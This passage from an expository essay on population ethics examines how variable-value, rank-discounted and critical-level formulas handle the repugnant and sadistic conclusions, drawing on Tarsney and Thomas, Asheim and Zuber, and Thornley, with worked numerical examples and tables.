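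They then apply the formula to ten billion people with very good lives, the population size in Parfit's statement of the repugnant conclusion. The total view requires more than 1 trillion people with 1% of that welfare for the larger population to be better, and the calibrated formula requires about 1.30 trillion. Spears and Stefánsson argue that anyone who finds the total view's implication repugnant should find this one repugnant too. They get a similar result, 1.13 trillion, for a formula that weights people by rank.

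The calibrated formula still rules out some exchanges. If the ten billion people are at welfare level 100, no number of people below about 0.43 can outscore them. At 0.5, it takes about 4.5 trillion people to outscore them, compared with 2 trillion on the total view. This would satisfy only someone who objects to replacing excellent lives with lives at 0.4 but not with lives at 0.5.

The formula comes even closer to the total view if the future population is larger. With 1,000 trillion future people instead of 1 trillion, α must be about 1,000 times larger, and the number of people needed at 1% of the welfare falls to about 1.0002 trillion. If the professor's life must never make things worse, however many people there are at welfare 10, then f must grow at least as fast as n^0.8. This means f has no upper limit, so the repugnant conclusion follows in full.

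The argument adapts a result about risk by the economist Matthew Rabin. He showed that people who maximise expected utility and would always turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. A utility curve that bends enough to explain caution over small sums therefore implies absurd caution over large ones. Similarly, if the curve for the value of extra people is flat enough to depart from the total view at large numbers, adding good lives to a very large and excellent world counts as a loss.

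Spears and Stefánsson mention that one could avoid this problem by limiting how much a person's welfare can contribute to the value of the world. If welfare above 2 counted only as 2, the professor in their example would no longer be below average, and α would not have to rise. But then raising a trillion people from 2 to 10 would not improve the world. A higher limit would make this less extreme, though gains above it would still count for nothing.

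A defender can also reject the judgment about the professor. In a world where nearly everyone is at 10, perhaps a life at 2 really is a small loss. Someone who already accepts Hurka's view of below-average lives may not find this much harder to accept. But the compromise was originally appealing because it would treat good lives better than averaging does.

The idea of diminishing value also fits ordinary population sizes poorly. With α at 2.3 trillion, the ten-billionth person adds less than half a per cent less to f than the first person did, which is hardly the diminishing value Hurka had in mind. If α is only 10 billion, value diminishes quickly over the range of sizes we are used to, but about 120 billion people have already lived, so f is within a thousandth of a per cent of its limit. A new person would then improve the world only if their welfare were above 99.99% of the average for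 everyone else in history, so the theory would in practice be the average view.

The comparison with endangered species has a similar weakness. We care about the last few members of a species because few are alive now, but f counts everyone who has ever lived. A nearly extinct species may have had many millions of members over its history, so under f its last survivors would add almost nothing. Applying f separately to each generation would suit the comparison better. But for large generations, this comes close to Grill's sum of averages, which people can game by moving births.

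### When most lives are beyond our influence

Spears and Stefánsson count only humans, for simplicity. Including animals or people on distant planets could make the population far larger. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) examine how various formulas behave when most of the population is a "background population" that stays the same whatever we choose.

They prove that as a background population with average welfare c grows, bounded variable-value formulas increasingly agree with a much simpler rule. This rule adds up w − c for each person whose existence or welfare depends on the choice, where w is that person's welfare. The background average becomes a critical level, so adding a life counts as an improvement only if its welfare is above c. The average view converges on the same rule.

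The proof depends on how quickly the effect of extra numbers disappears. Suppose the background contains 1,000 people and f(n) = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). One more person at welfare w raises f by less than 10^−45 but changes the average by (w − c)/1,001, so almost all of the change in the score comes from the average. The same happens for any bounded f whose increases never get larger as n grows, though it may take a much bigger background. Since f can stay nearly proportional to n up to any population size we choose, no single background size is large enough for every such f.

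The table compares three possible additions to a background of a billion people. Each entry is the sum of w − c, and the highest entry in each row marks the best addition.

| Background average | Add 100 people at 100 | Add 20,000 people at 1 | Add 1,000 people at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | −1,780,000 | −100,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |
| −50 | 15,000 | 1,020,000 | 40,000 |

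The people we could create are the same in every row. Without a background population, the 100 excellent lives would score about 1,000 on the bounded formula and the 20,000 drab ones only 10. With a neutral background, the drab lives are the better addition, which Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition. When the background is at 90, creating 1,000 miserable people counts as better than creating the 20,000 with drab lives, and when it is at −50, it counts as better than creating the 100 with excellent lives.

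The background in real choices is probably very large. Tarsney and Thomas start with a deliberately low estimate of 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time, a tenth of which die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. Some philosophers would give a mouse less weight than a human, but even if we weight mammals by their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is still about 10^13, or 1,000 times the present human population.

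Together with the calibration, these estimates create a problem for the formula's defender. Mammals alone outnumber the calibrated α of 2.3 trillion by more than 100,000 to one, so a formula that counts them equally would have reached its limit long ago. Its verdicts would then depend on how good the animals' lives were. Tarsney and Thomas think average welfare among small, short-lived animals is probably close to zero, perhaps slightly below. If it is zero, the formula agrees with the total view about nearly every choice we face. If it is slightly below zero, the formula counts adding slightly bad lives as an improvement.

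The value that the average view places on human survival can depend heavily on the background population. Tarsney and Thomas calculate this value assuming that 10^17 future people would live twice as well as the present generation and that the background average is zero. With no background population, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth a loss of about two billionths of the present generation's average welfare. With 10^20 beings in the background, the same cut is worth a loss of about 2% of that welfare. In a 2020 draft of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, they add that variable-value formulas favour survival over extinction whenever the average view does, as long as the outcome with survival has a score of at least zero.

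One proposal is to ignore everyone our choices cannot affect by applying the formula only to lives in our causal future, which excludes the ancient Egyptians and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that an act could then count as good because it made our own region of the universe better, even if it made the universe as a whole worse. People who share the same values but act at different times could also work against each other. The following case multiplies the numbers in their example by 100 so that it works for the bounded formula as well as for averaging.

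Ann chooses first. She can create 100 people at 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or 100 people at −1, who will live after he chooses. Ben can then create 300 people at 5 or 100 people at 6. If Ann creates the people at 0, Ben ignores them because they belong to the past, and he creates the 100 people at 6, so the average from Ann's point of view is 3. If she creates the people at −1, Ben has to count them, and he gets a higher average, 3.5, by creating the 300 people at 5. So Ann creates 100 people with bad lives to change Ben's decision. Both would have preferred the people at 0 followed by the 300 at 5, which averages 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

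Outsiders can manipulate the formula too. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The two sides can exchange messages but cannot otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans breed an enormous number of tiny animals with bland lives near zero and send us proof. Our background average falls close to zero, and we then make the choices that the total view recommends. The Andromedans might find this easier than creating happy lives themselves. We could not do the same to them, because on the total view the number and quality of lives here make no difference to their choices.

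Bounded variable-value formulas can be manipulated in the same way. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a strong reason to reject them, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way. They also point out in their draft that the scheme would have little effect if the rest of the universe already contained a much larger population that neither side could change.

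## Weighting people by their rank in welfare

Hurka's and Ng's formulas give extra people less weight the more people there are. Another method is to rank people by welfare and multiply each successive person's welfare by a smaller weight. If each weight is a fixed fraction β of the one before, the weights 1, β, β², … add up to less than 1/(1 − β), however many people there are. With β = 0.99, this limit is 100. As with a bounded f, the limit blocks the repugnant conclusion.

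Most of the other results depend on who is ranked first. Sider's formula ranks the people with the best lives first, while *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) starts with the worst-off.

### Putting the best-off first

Sider called his formula geometrism. It uses two lines, one for lives at or above zero, with the best-off first, and one for lives below zero, with the worst-off first. If g₁ is the highest good welfare level and b₁ the lowest bad one,

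V = (g₁ + βg₂ + β²g₃ + …) + (b₁ + βb₂ + β²b₃ + …)

Adding a good life always raises this score, because the new person takes a place in the line and everyone with less welfare moves back by one. Each place then holds someone at least as well off as before, and there is one more place at the end. By the same reasoning, adding a bad life always lowers the score. Geometrism therefore avoids the sadistic conclusion as well as the repugnant one, and adding a hermit with a good life improves the world no matter how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

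Geometrism can rank an unequal population above an equal one that has more total welfare. With β = 0.5, two people at 16 and 3 score 16 + 1.5 = 17.5, while two people at 10 score only 10 + 5 = 15, even though the unequal pair's total is 19 and the equal pair's is 20. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, note that when everyone's welfare is positive, geometrism counts any transfer of welfare from a worse-off person to a better-off one as an improvement.

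Sider thought the most plausible versions would have β close to 1, which makes the preference for inequality mild between two people. In large populations, the preference is strong again. With β = 0.99, ten billion people at welfare 100 score 10,000. If 69 of them rise to 200 and everyone else falls to 1, the score rises to about 10,053, while total welfare falls from 1,000 billion to about 10 billion.

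Sider offered the view only as a counterexample to Hudson's claim about compromise theories, so it didn't have to be a good theory. In a footnote, Sider acknowledged that the formula has "rather extreme results" for distributive justice and that the Egyptians matter again as soon as someone creates two hermits.

For example, take β = 0.5 and suppose we can create two hermits with welfare 12 and 1, or two with welfare 9 and 8. If nobody else ever lives, the pairs score 12.5 and 13, so the second pair is better. If one Egyptian lived at welfare 10, the scores are 17.25 and 16.5, so the first pair is better. The order changes because the Egyptian outranks only one hermit in the first pair but both in the second, and each hermit who is outranked gets less weight.

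### Putting the worst-off first

Asheim and Zuber's formula uses a single line that starts with the person whose welfare is lowest. In its simplest form,

V = u₁ + βu₂ + β²u₃ + …, where u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and so on

The general version converts each person's welfare u into a value φ(u), then subtracts φ(c), where c is a fixed welfare level of zero or higher. The simple form sets c at zero and leaves welfare unconverted. With β = 0.5, the two people at 10 still score 15, but the pair at 3 and 16 now scores 3 + 8 = 11.

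Asheim and Zuber had climate policy in mind. Economic models of climate change usually discount welfare by its date, which gives people living centuries from now almost no weight. Discounting by rank gives similar results as long as each generation is better off than the one before. But if climate change makes a later generation worse off than we are, that generation gets more weight than we do.

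A newcomer near the front pushes better-off people back, which reduces the weight on their welfare. One person at 1,000 scores 1,000. With β = 0.99, adding a second person at 1 gives 1 + 990 = 991, so the addition lowers the score. The score rises only if the newcomer's welfare is above 10. If everyone else is at 100, the required level is 9.6 when there are ten other people, 63.4 when there are a hundred and 99.996 when there are a thousand. Bossert and colleagues prefer to call c a reference level rather than a critical level because adding someone at c leaves the score unchanged only when nobody is above c.

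Asheim and Zuber also ask how many people should share a fixed stock of goods. Suppose the stock could keep 1,000 people exactly at the neutral level. In a version of their model where each extra unit of consumption adds less to welfare, the best population without rank weights is 500 people, each with twice the neutral level of consumption. With rank weights and β = 0.99, it is about 217 people, each with 4.6 times the neutral level. The gap widens as the stock grows. For a stock that could keep a trillion people at the neutral level, the best population is 500 billion without rank weights and about 2,300 with them.

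A defender would choose a β much closer to 1 for the real world. Asheim and Zuber prove that this postpones such results but cannot prevent them. For any β below 1, copying every person in two populations enough times makes the formula rank the populations almost as if only the worst-off mattered, with the next worst-off breaking ties. As Spears and Stefánsson's calculation about the professor showed, weights that shrink slowly enough to avoid counting good lives as losses also bring the formula close to the total view.

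### A distant population in bliss

Now suppose that an enormous population in a distant galaxy lives, or once lived, at 100. With β = 0.99, its score is practically 10,000. Here is what various additions on Earth would do:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Add one person at 90 | 9,990 |
| Add one person at −0.5 | 9,899.5 |
| Add 100 people at 50 | 6,830 |

The birth of anyone with welfare below 100 counts as a loss. If nobody on Earth can expect to live as well as these strangers, the formula implies that it would be best for humanity to have no more children. It also implies the sadistic conclusion, because it ranks adding the 100 people with good lives far below adding the one person at −0.5.

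Only better-off strangers have this effect. People who are worse off than everyone our choice involves come earlier in the order, and counting them multiplies the weights of everyone involved by the same factor, so the ranking of our options stays the same. In this respect the formula is harder to manipulate than averaging. The Andromedans who bred bland little animals to change our average could not discourage us from having happy children with those animals. They would have to create beings who were happier still.

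Tarsney and Thomas give an extreme example. Suppose 198,000 people live at 1 and 2,000 live at 100, for an average of about 2. Adding one person at 99, together with any number of people at 1,000, lowers the score. The person at 99 moves the 2,000 people at 100 back one place in the ranking, which lowers the score slightly more than the new life raises it. The people at 1,000 rank so far back that they have almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy to us".

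### Ignoring people we cannot affect

As with the average view, a defender can count only the people we can affect. The value of births on Earth then no longer depends on the distant galaxy. This makes the formula less elegant, because the same population can have different scores depending on who is choosing. A defender might gladly accept that to keep the formula's other verdicts, but the restriction also makes new exploits possible.

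Suppose the rank-weighted total leaves out the dead. A planner can create one person at 1,000 now and, after that person has died, a second person at 5. Together they score 5 + (0.99 × 1,000) = 995, which is less than the 1,000 the first person scores alone, so at the outset the planner wants only the first person to exist. But once the first person is dead, creating the second adds 5, so the planner will want to do it. A planner who foresees this will prefer to take four units from the first person if doing so makes the second birth impossible, because that scores 996 instead of 995. The first person then lives alone at 996, when they could have lived alone at 1,000 if the planner had simply not created the second.

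Asheim and Zuber accept that the formula must count the dead to give consistent advice over time. Leaving out the dead and distant aliens wouldn't remove the original problem. Tarsney and Thomas point out that most choices have little effect on how many people live at each level of welfare, even in the near future. If humanity has a long and blissful future, we can affect the people in it, so they count even if the dead and distant aliens don't, and a child born today at 90 still lowers the score.

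The decree could instead leave out everyone whose welfare is the same in the two outcomes being compared. That would remove blissful descendants from a couple's decision if the child would not affect them. But the comparisons no longer fit together, as three choices between possible histories show:

| Earlier option | Later option | Scores on the revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| First person alone at 1,000 | First person at 1,000, second at 5 | 0 and 5 |
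| First person at 1,000, second at 5 | Both at 502 | 995 and 998.98 |
| Both at 502 | First person alone at 999.5 | 998.98 and 999.5 |

In the top row, only the second person counts, because the first is equally well off either way. In the other rows, everyone counts. The later option wins in every row, but a planner who followed these verdicts would end up with the first person alone again, half a unit worse off than at the start.

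This is the mere addition argument again. The original formula blocks it by counting the addition of the person at 5 as a loss. Ignoring unaffected people makes that addition count as a gain, and the formula is then no longer transitive.

### What Asheim and Zuber prove

Asheim and Zuber derive their formula from seven conditions, two of which keep a limited form of separability. Adding the same person to two populations doesn't change how the populations rank if that person is worse off than everyone in both. The same holds if the person is better off than everyone in both, as long as the two populations are the same size. Full separability would require this for any added person, whatever their welfare.

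Asheim and Zuber prove that the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion and the very sadistic conclusion, which says that for any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is worse. The simple form avoids the very sadistic conclusion because a population of good lives scores above zero and a population of terrible lives scores below it. Adding a life below zero always makes things worse, which isn't true on the average view. They also show that no formula of Ng's type has all three of these properties.

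The very sadistic conclusion compares whole populations, so avoiding it does not rule out the ordinary sadistic conclusion, which compares additions. The table of births on Earth is an example. Asheim and Zuber can limit such cases by choosing a φ with an upper bound. If φ(0) = 0, no life can count for more than 100 and β = 0.99, then adding 69 people whose lives count as −100 is never better than adding any number of good lives, whoever else exists. But adding one mildly bad life can still be better than adding 100 good ones.

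They also prove that the formula avoids the reverse repugnant conclusion, that one person is better than any number of people who all have the same, even slightly lower, welfare. But avoiding this requires only that some population at the lower level rank above that one person. With β = 0.99, 459 people at welfare 100 still rank above any number of people at 99. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) gives a similar example, in which 1,000 people at 100 rank above a million at 99.

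Asheim and Zuber later show that the weights need not shrink by a constant fraction. They consider all formulas that subtract a reference level from each person's welfare, multiply the result by a fixed weight for that person's place in the line, and add up the products. No place can have more weight than the one before it. Such a formula avoids the repugnant, very sadistic and reverse repugnant conclusions exactly when the second person has some weight and the sum of all the weights is finite. If the sum is infinite and the reference level is zero, enough people just above zero can outweigh any population. If the sum is infinite and the reference level is above zero, enough people with good lives below that level can score worse than any population of terrible lives. If only the first person has any weight, one happy individual outranks a large population that is slightly less happy.

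In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson question how much it matters to avoid the repugnant conclusion. They prove that every plausible ordering implies some version of it once the populations can include people whom the choice does not affect.

### Why they accept the costs

Under this formula, a small gain to one person can outweigh large losses to many. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* compares a million people at welfare 100 with a population that has one person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300. With β = 0.99, the scores are 10,000 and about 9,991, so sparing one person a loss of 10 outweighs giving 999,000 people 200 units each.

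Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this drawback but accept it because of a dilemma that the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden described. On the total view, tiny gains for enough well-off people can justify a huge loss for the worst-off person. If only the worst-off count, the smallest gain for them can justify a loss for everyone else. Under fairly weak assumptions, a formula must allow one of these extremes if its rankings never change when every person is copied the same number of times.

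Rank-discounting gives up that last condition and avoids both extremes. With β = 0.99, if the worst-off person loses 100 units, no number of one-unit gains for others can make up for it. If the loss is 50, one-unit gains for 70 others are enough, provided those people rank near the bottom in welfare. When thousands of people with unchanged welfare rank between them and the worst-off person, their gains count for almost nothing, and in practice the formula comes close to the second extreme.

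Asheim and Zuber also accept that adding a good life can make a population worse. They point out that adding people with low positive welfare may increase inequality, a common objection to mere addition. The philosopher Erik Carlson had proved that if a formula always counts mere additions as improvements, and always ranks an equal population above an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, it implies something close to the repugnant conclusion. Geometrism satisfies only the first principle, and Asheim and Zuber's formula satisfies only the second.

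The appeal to inequality works well enough for the person at 1 who joins someone at 1,000, but, as Tarsney and Thomas argue, it doesn't explain all of the formula's verdicts. Suppose that 200 people live at 1 and 10,000 live at 100, and someone is born at 99. The newcomer raises the average, which was about 98.1, and reduces the average gap in welfare between two people, because 99 is close to the level of the large majority. Nobody else is affected, but with β = 0.99 the score still falls.

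## Subtracting a fixed amount for every life

In every repair so far, people whom a choice does not affect can change which option is better. Critical-level utilitarianism, which the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced in 1984, doesn't have this problem. It subtracts a constant c, the critical level, from each person's welfare and adds up the results. For N people with average welfare Q,

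V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c) = N × (Q − c)

A new life at welfare w changes the score by w − c, no matter who else exists. With c = 5, a child at welfare 50 adds 45 points whether the ancient Egyptians averaged 40 or 100. The rule subtracts the same c for a life of one day as for a life of ninety years, which allows a different kind of gaming.

If c is zero, the formula is the total view. Bossert and colleagues note that the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when c is positive. With c at 5, each person at welfare 1 lowers the score by 4, so population Z can never outrank A, however many people Z contains.

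In a very large world, averaging resembles this formula, but its critical level changes with the average welfare of the background population. Blackorby and Donaldson's critical level, c, is fixed, so the Andromedans could not influence our choices by breeding small animals with bland lives.

### The argument from separability

Tarsney and Thomas state separability as the rule that adding the same people to two populations never changes their ranking. Many formulas satisfy this rule, but only a single family also meets a few other standard conditions, most of which Sakamoto states formally.

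- Completeness: of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which welfare level.
- Strong Pareto: raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement.
- Continuity: if one population is better than another, a small enough change in people's welfare does not reverse the ranking.
- Existence of a critical level, which *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) lists as a separate axiom: for some population, there is a welfare level at which adding a person leaves it exactly as good as before.

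For populations of equal size, a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu implies that any ranking that meets these conditions orders them by the sum of some increasing function of each person's welfare. In the simplest case, this is the sum of welfare itself. Now suppose that adding someone at welfare level c to one particular population leaves it equally good. By separability, the same holds for every population, because the people already in it can't affect the comparison. We can therefore compare populations of different sizes by adding people at level c to the smaller one until the sizes match, and then comparing the sums.

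Take five people at 10 and eight people at 8, with c = 5. Adding three people at 5 to the first group brings its sum to 65, against 64 for the second, so the smaller group is better. Subtracting 5 for each person gives the same ranking, 25 to 24. On the total view, the larger group is better, 64 to 50.

The family also includes formulas that give extra weight to gains for the worse-off, as well as the total view, in which c is zero. The argument therefore doesn't show that c is above zero. But anyone who accepts all the conditions and rejects the repugnant conclusion must set c above zero.

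### Good lives that count as losses

With c = 5, adding 1,000 people at welfare 4 lowers the total by 1,000 points, while adding ten people at −50 lowers it by only 550. The formula therefore implies the sadistic conclusion that it is better to create ten people with terrible lives than 1,000 people with good ones.

Because unaffected people drop out of the comparison, the same arithmetic applies to whole populations. Ten billion people at −100 score −1,050 billion. A population at welfare 4 scores lower than that once it has more than 1,050 billion members, and at welfare 4.9 the threshold is 10,500 billion. In general, n people at −b rank above m people at a positive level w below c once m exceeds n(b + c)/(c − w). So for any population of terrible lives, a large enough population with positive welfare below c ranks as worse. This is the very sadistic conclusion, which Asheim and Zuber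 designed their rank-weighted formula to avoid.

A negative c would create the reverse problem. At c = −5, a life at −1 adds four points to the total, so a large enough population of slightly bad lives outranks any population of wonderful ones.

Some exploits involve no bad lives. With c back at 5, suppose ten people live at 100 and another 1,000 live at 4. The score is 950 − 1,000 = −50. If the ten instead live at 1 and the others never exist, the score is −40. The second outcome scores higher, although each of the ten loses 99 units and 1,000 good lives are never lived.

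### Whether "sadistic" is a fair description

In the blog post *embracing the sadistic conclusion*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the conclusion's name is misleading, for much the same reason as Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill. The critical-level formula counts each of the ten people at −50 as a loss of 55 points, and it would rank helping them, or not creating them, as better if either were possible. Armstrong thinks the real dispute is whether creating barely good lives can be bad. Anyone who grants that it can should not be surprised that creating enough of them is worse than some other bad thing. In *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, Subramanian (2023) also argues that the sadistic conclusion threatens critical-level utilitarianism less than it appears to.

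This defence suits critical-level utilitarianism better than averaging, which can count adding people in torment as an improvement. With a positive c, adding a life with welfare below zero always lowers the critical-level score.

Even so, if the only options are the 1,000 good lives and the ten terrible ones, the formula ranks the terrible ones higher. One commenter on Armstrong's post granted that this result might not deserve to be called "sadistic", but still found it highly counterintuitive that many slightly good lives could be worse than one slightly bad life.

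Armstrong gives a permanent underclass as an example of good lives that it would be bad to create. Another commenter objected that this example brings in other reasons for disapproval, because belonging to an underclass makes people's lives worse and having one probably harms the rest of society. The commenter suggested imagining instead a second population, with less good lives, that never meets or hears of the first.

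This cleaner case is harder for critical-level utilitarians. An egalitarian could still object that the newcomers make the world less equal, but separability prevents critical-level utilitarians from appealing to how well other people live. The 1,000 people at 4 would lower the total by 1,000 points even if nobody else ever existed. Armstrong's reply shows that the formula doesn't favour misery, but it doesn't explain why a life that is good for the person living it should count as a loss.

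Armstrong also thinks people underestimate how bad a life just above zero would be. He describes a village woman who suffers repeated violence, outlives all her children and dies alone in great pain. If a life at 4 were like that, counting it as a loss would seem reasonable. But a commenter guessed that such a life is well below zero. If so, it is already a loss on the total view, without subtracting c.

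### Lives just above and just below the line

A positive c also allows a milder repugnant conclusion. With c = 5, people at 6 add one point each, so more than 950 billion of them outrank 10 billion people at 100. *Cómo no evitar la conclusión muy repugnante* (Rozas 2024) gives an example that includes people in torment. A million people at 80 score 75 million, while 999 million people at 6 and a million at −80 together score 914 million.

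A defender can raise the subtracted amount, c, until lives just above it seem good enough for a large number of them to outweigh excellent lives. If c is 40, perhaps lives at 41 are that good. But people at 39 then count as losses, and enough of them count as worse than any given population in torment.

In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* (2022), the philosopher Elliott Thornley combines these two problems. He imagines two lives that differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain, with the critical level between them. Suppose c is again 5 and the lives are at 5.01 and 4.99. A population of 110,000 billion people at 5.01 scores 1,100 billion, which beats 10 billion people at 100. The same number of people at 4.99 scores −1,100 billion, which is worse than 10 billion people at −100.

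The total view has a similar jump at zero, but zero at least separates lives that are good for people from lives that are bad for them. Thornley adds that even a single life just above the critical level is better than any number of lives just below it. If the lives are long and turbulent, it's hard to believe that a hangnail could make so much difference.

### A range of critical levels

The next repair replaces the single critical level with a range, for instance from 0 to 10. One population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every critical level in the range. If different levels give conflicting answers, the populations are incomparable. Adding someone with a welfare of 4 then makes the world neither better nor worse, which matches a common intuition about creating people. The philosopher John Broome defends a version in which it is indeterminate where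 in the range the true critical level lies.

Scores change in a straight line as c changes, so we only need to check the two ends of the range:

| Options | Scores at c = 0 | Scores at c = 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 4, or 10 at −50 | 4,000 and −500 | −6,000 and −600 | Incomparable |
| 10 people at 100, or 2,000 at 1 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 900 and −18,000 | Incomparable |
| 10 people at 100, or 2,000 at 11 | 1,000 and 22,000 | 900 and 2,000 | The 2,000 are better |

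The range removes the sadistic verdict in the top row and the repugnant one in the middle row, though lives just above 10 can still outweigh excellent ones. But it makes the first two pairs incomparable, and most people disagree, thinking that the 1,000 good lives are better than the ten terrible ones. Rozas makes the same complaint about replacing excellent lives with a mixture of drab and terrible ones. The original population seems clearly better, but a range may imply only that it isn't worse.

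If the range started at 3, the ten people at 100 would be better than the 2,000 at 1. But then, for every c in the range, 1,000 people at 2 would be worse than ten at −50, so the sadistic conclusion would return.

Incomparability also creates new exploits. Broome observed that adding neutral lives can make two outcomes incomparable despite good or bad changes elsewhere. Suppose c ranges from 0 to 10, and ten people fall from 100 to −50 while 301 people come into existence at 5. At c = 0 the score rises from 1,000 to 1,005, but at c = 10 it falls from 900 to −2,105. Because the two scores disagree, the new outcome is not worse than the old one. A government whose only duty was to avoid making things worse could therefore offset any harm by arranging enough births.

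Neutral lives can cancel out benefits too. Ten people at 100 plus 223 people at 1 are not better than ten people at −100, because at c = 10 the first population scores −1,107 and the second scores −1,100. Thornley shows that any range leads to results like this, even when the added lives contain some happiness and no suffering, or the reverse.

A planner can also end up with a worse plan than she started with through a series of choices. Suppose she intends to create ten people at 100. She switches to a plan that adds 100 people at 5, which is not worse than the first. She then switches to a plan that creates only the original ten, at 90, which is not worse than the second. All ten are now worse off than under the first plan. She could avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one she has given up, but then her choice would depend on past options as well as present ones.

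### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley thinks part of the trouble comes from measuring welfare with a single number. When two populations are the same size, c cancels out, so a critical range never makes them incomparable. Yet a turbulent life, full of great joys and miseries, may be neither better nor worse than a drab life of muzak and potatoes. The two don't seem equally good either, because adding ketchup would improve the drab life slightly without making it better than the turbulent one.

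His alternative keeps the good and bad things in a life separate and allows a range of exchange rates between them. In the simplest version, a life has h units of happiness and s units of suffering, and its welfare is r × h − (1 − r) × s. One population is at least as good as another if its total welfare is at least as high for every acceptable r. Here are four lives, with r ranging from 0.4 to 0.6:

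| Happiness | Suffering | Welfare at r = 0.4 | Welfare at r = 0.6 | Effect of adding the life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Better |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Better |
| 9 | 9 | −1.8 | 1.8 | Neither |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 | Worse |

A hangnail can therefore turn a nearly empty life from good to bad, but it can't do this to a turbulent life. The view keeps separability but gives up completeness. It avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding a life improves the world exactly when that life is good for the person who lives it. Adding lives with some happiness and no suffering always improves the world, so these lives can no longer cancel out a benefit.

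The repugnant conclusion returns, however, because enough lives with a little happiness and no suffering outrank any population of excellent lives. Thornley finds this less troubling than it sounds. He argues that a person living on muzak and potatoes would get bored, so we should instead imagine a life of dreamless sleep plus the pleasure of one gumdrop. This describes the lives more clearly, but trading ten billion excellent lives for a vast number of them hardly seems more attractive.

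Mixed lives can still offset harms. Suppose ten people have 100 units of happiness each and no suffering. Halving their happiness while creating 167 people with 9 units of happiness and 9 of suffering each is not worse than leaving the ten alone. At r = 0.6, the ten lose 300 points in total and the newcomers add 300.6. Thornley accepts that lives containing some good can neutralise something bad. But these newcomers have as much suffering as happiness, and it is hard to see why creating them should excuse the harm to the ten.

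## Short lives, replacement and penalties for death

On the total view, new lives can make up for any harm to existing people, including their deaths. Suppose a woman of 40 can expect another 40 good years, and each good year adds one unit of welfare. If she dies painlessly and a new person comes into existence and has 40 good years, the total stays the same. If the new person has 41 good years, the total rises, so the exchange is an improvement on this view.

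Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, describes a case without any killing. In one outcome, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion do the same. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody follows them. Every year is equally good, so the total view ranks the outcomes equally. Many people think the longer lives are better, and some would accept a lower total to get them.

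Some advocates of life extension appeal to rights. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, sees no moral difference between shortening a life and failing to extend it. Arrhenius replies that de Grey simply postulates a right to go on living and relies on a very controversial view of omissions. Arrhenius also criticizes Leon Kass's argument against life extension, that a life without death would not be a human one. He objects that the argument doesn't apply to moderate extensions, and that a non-human life might be better than a human one.

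### Replacing everyone

In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument that utilitarians cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive, provided that equally happy people take their place. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) notes that philosophers have barely discussed it since. Yet they still reject negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts, because it implies that killing everyone would be right. Knutsson thinks traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to this kind of objection. In a case he calls "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill every sentient being on the planet and replace them with new ones, perhaps sentient machines, whose total welfare would be slightly higher. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims already live in a world without suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in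 both cases.

Utilitarians have three standard replies to smaller cases of this kind, such as the surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others. They can accept the killing, argue that it would almost never be the best option in real life, or argue that people do more good by following firm rules than by calculating. The last two replies concern what people should do in practice, so they don't change the ranking of outcomes, on which it would be better if a disease painlessly killed the existing people and happier beings then appeared.

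The replacement is easier to accept if it happens gradually. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who looks forward to humanity being replaced by wiser and happier successors, first genetically improved beings and later artificial ones. Tännsjö doesn't propose killing anyone, and ordinary deaths and births could bring about this change. Part of the objection to "Suboptimal Earth" is therefore an objection to killing. But people who prefer the longer lives in Arrhenius's case have a further objection, and several repairs seem to address it.

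### Extra weight for the worse-off

Prioritarianism gives more weight to a gain in welfare the worse off the person who receives it is. It is one of the most popular repairs for the total view's indifference to inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it by the formula

V = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where g rises with lifetime welfare, but more and more slowly. Let g be the square root. Two people at 50 then score about 14.1, while one at 100 and one at zero score only 10, so the formula prefers equality.

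When the number of people can vary, the same curve rewards short lives. Here are four ways to divide 80 good years, in an original illustration:

| Lives | Total welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| One life of 80 | 80 | 8.9 |
| Two lives of 40 | 80 | 12.6 |
| Eight lives of 10 | 80 | 25.3 |
| Eighty lives of 1 | 80 | 80 |

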